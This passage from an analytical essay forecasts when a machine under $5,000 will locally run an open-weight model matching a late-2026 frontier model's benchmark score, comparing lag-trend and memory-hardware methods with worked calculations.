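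Forecasters who track only operations per second will therefore underrate new chips for agent work. But the 4.6 figure is a poor guide to home machines, because it covers the whole stock of chips and so includes growth from companies buying more of them. It also reflects gains from serving many people at once. When Epoch AI checked the model against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The gain from the next generation will probably be smaller too, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's VR200 to do about 2.2 times the work of a GB300.

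### The case for starting from hardware

Memory requirements can rule out some forecasts, which trends in benchmark scores cannot do. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB at 4 bits, so nobody will run it at a comfortable speed on a 64 GB machine, whatever software they use. Small models probably also face a looser limit on how much they can know, as Qwen3.5 27B's poor score on factual knowledge suggested. A lag trend doesn't account for these limits, which is why Epoch AI's straight lines for LMArena eventually put models that run on gaming cards ahead of the frontier.

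Product cycles make the memory limit easy to predict a year ahead. Nvidia's top gaming card gained 8 GB in 27 months, and Apple's top laptop has gained no memory since 2023. Households almost certainly won't be able to buy much more memory at the same price in twelve months, and forecasters can be more confident about this than about next year's AI models.

Memory bandwidth has also risen steadily. ALLPCB, summarising an analysis of AI chips, reports that memory bandwidth doubles every 4.1 years, memory capacity every 4 years and computing speed every 2.3 years. Bandwidth in Apple's laptops rose at a similar rate between the M3 Max and the M5 Max, equivalent to doubling every 3.8 years. If these rates hold, a machine in four years will process prompts about three times as fast and generate text about twice as fast with the same model.

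The trend is steady over years and across many products, but within a single product cycle it can stall and prices can rise. *Local Hardware and Model Bounds Database*, which tracks memory by the price of the whole machine, shows 128 GB available for $3,000 to $5,000 by 2025 and 2026. Its charts show the best value so far, so they can only go up or stay level. They keep the 512 GB Mac Studio as the 2026 record for machines costing $5,000 to $10,000, although Apple now charges $22,299 for that much memory. A forecaster who extends such a chart will miss a shortage.

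Hardware evidence should outweigh the lag trend when the question names a particular large model, because that model's size is fixed. It should also carry more weight when the question sets a price, a minimum speed or a long prompt, or when the answer is due within a year, before a new generation of machines arrives. The lag trend is a much better guide when the question is only about ability on a machine that people already own. If the parameters needed for a given ability halve every six months, a year of model progress is worth a fourfold increase in memory, while memory that doubles every four years grows by only 19 percent in a year.

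Many real questions mix the two. People want the ability of a current frontier model, at a price, with usable speed.

### One forecast made two ways

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. When will a machine under $5,000 run an open-weight model that matches that score, generating 20 tokens a second and processing a 50,000-token prompt within a minute?

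The question needs a fixed version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 in September and its successor 65 in November, because the tests had changed in between. News reports of the 65 leave out the index version, which was probably one of the 5.0 versions, on which Qwen3.8 27B scores only 20. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, including one of factual knowledge and several built around long tasks, none of which are easy for small models. The forecast assumes that Artificial Analysis or somebody else will still be able to run these tests when a candidate appears.

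**The machine.** Nvidia's 64 GB DGX Spark is a convenient starting point because it costs $4,999 and reads 273 GB a second. The 96 GB Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra misses the limit by $500. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The operating system and other programs take 8 GB, and the stored results for a 50,000-token context take 4 GB, about a quarter of what Llama 3 70B would need.
- Parameters take 0.54 bytes each, with no loss in the score.
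- The machine achieves half of its theoretical writing speed with a mixture of experts, between the 42 percent that Ollama measured and the 56 percent implied by Nvidia's own figure.
- The smaller Spark computes as fast as the original, which sustained about 112 trillion operations a second in LMSYS's prompt test.

That leaves 52 GB for parameters, or about 96 billion of them. To write 20 tokens a second the machine can read at most 273 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = 6.8 GB per token. The stored context uses 4 GB of that, so the model can have about 5 billion active parameters. Reading the prompt would take

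50,000 × 2 × 5 billion ÷ 112 trillion ≈ 4.5 seconds

and would still fit within the minute if it were ten times slower.

The model must have at most about 96 billion parameters, with about 5 percent active. That is roughly the shape of gpt-oss-120b, but somewhat smaller. A dense model would run slowly. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, takes up 15 GB plus the stored context and would write about 10 tokens a second on this machine.

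The fastest plausible path, estimated from the lag, adds two short delays. Open models of any size have been about four months behind the frontier, which gives March 2027. Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM 5.2 about two months after Osman set GLM 5.2 as his target, so a similar step gives May 2027. The total delay of six months is one end of Epoch AI's range for gaming cards.

A 12-month lag, the figure for small models on LMArena and Epoch AI's capabilities index, gives November 2027. But that lag may be growing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows that a model can trail by only a few months and still score well below the best one. In June, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of both.

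The capabilities index gives a later date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it, above the earlier trend. The best small open model in the index's April 2026 comparison scored 145, and such models had gained 14 points in 16 months. At that pace, they would gain the remaining 29 points in another 33 months, by January 2029. This date is probably too late, because the calculation leaves out the strong models of August 2026 and assumes a gaming card, which has less memory than the Spark.

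The lag route therefore gives a range from May 2027 to January 2029, with late 2027 near the middle of what past lags suggest.

**From the hardware.** This route starts with the size of the first open model that matches Fable 5.2, and asks when a model of that ability will fit on the machine. It assumes that the first match arrives in March 2027 and has between 1 trillion parameters, like Kimi K2.6, and 2.8 trillion, like Kimi K3. From then on the memory that $5,000 buys doubles every four years. The number of parameters needed for the same ability halves at one of the rates from the studies above. If h is that halving time in months, the wait is

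months = log₂(starting parameters ÷ 96 billion) ÷ (1 ÷ h + 1 ÷ 48)

| Parameters needed halve every | Starting from 1 trillion | Starting from 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | February 2028 | July 2028 |
| 6 months | September 2028 | May 2029 |
| 15 months | May 2030 | late 2031 |
| never | 2040 | 2046 |

The last row is the forecast from chips alone, and nothing in the record of the past three years supports it. Without it, forecasts for the hardware route range from February 2028 to late 2031. The 3.5-month row looks fast, but the drop in size from GPT-4 to Phi-4 was larger and slightly quicker. However, GPT-4 was easy to shrink, and this question includes a test of factual knowledge, so six months seems a safer assumption.

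The date ranges from the two routes overlap from February 2028 to January 2029. Late 2028 is a reasonable single estimate, since the lag route relies mostly on easier tests than the ones in this question, and the hardware route uses a machine bought at shortage prices.

The forecast depends far more on how fast models shrink than on anything else, including the hardware assumptions. If models halve in size every 15 months instead of every 3.5, the date moves back by more than two years for the smaller starting model and more than three for the larger one. If memory per dollar didn't improve at all, the forecast for the 2.8-trillion model at six months per halving would slip by only about three months. If $5,000 still bought 128 GB, as it did when the Spark first went on sale, the date would be about four to six months earlier at the two faster rates of shrinking.
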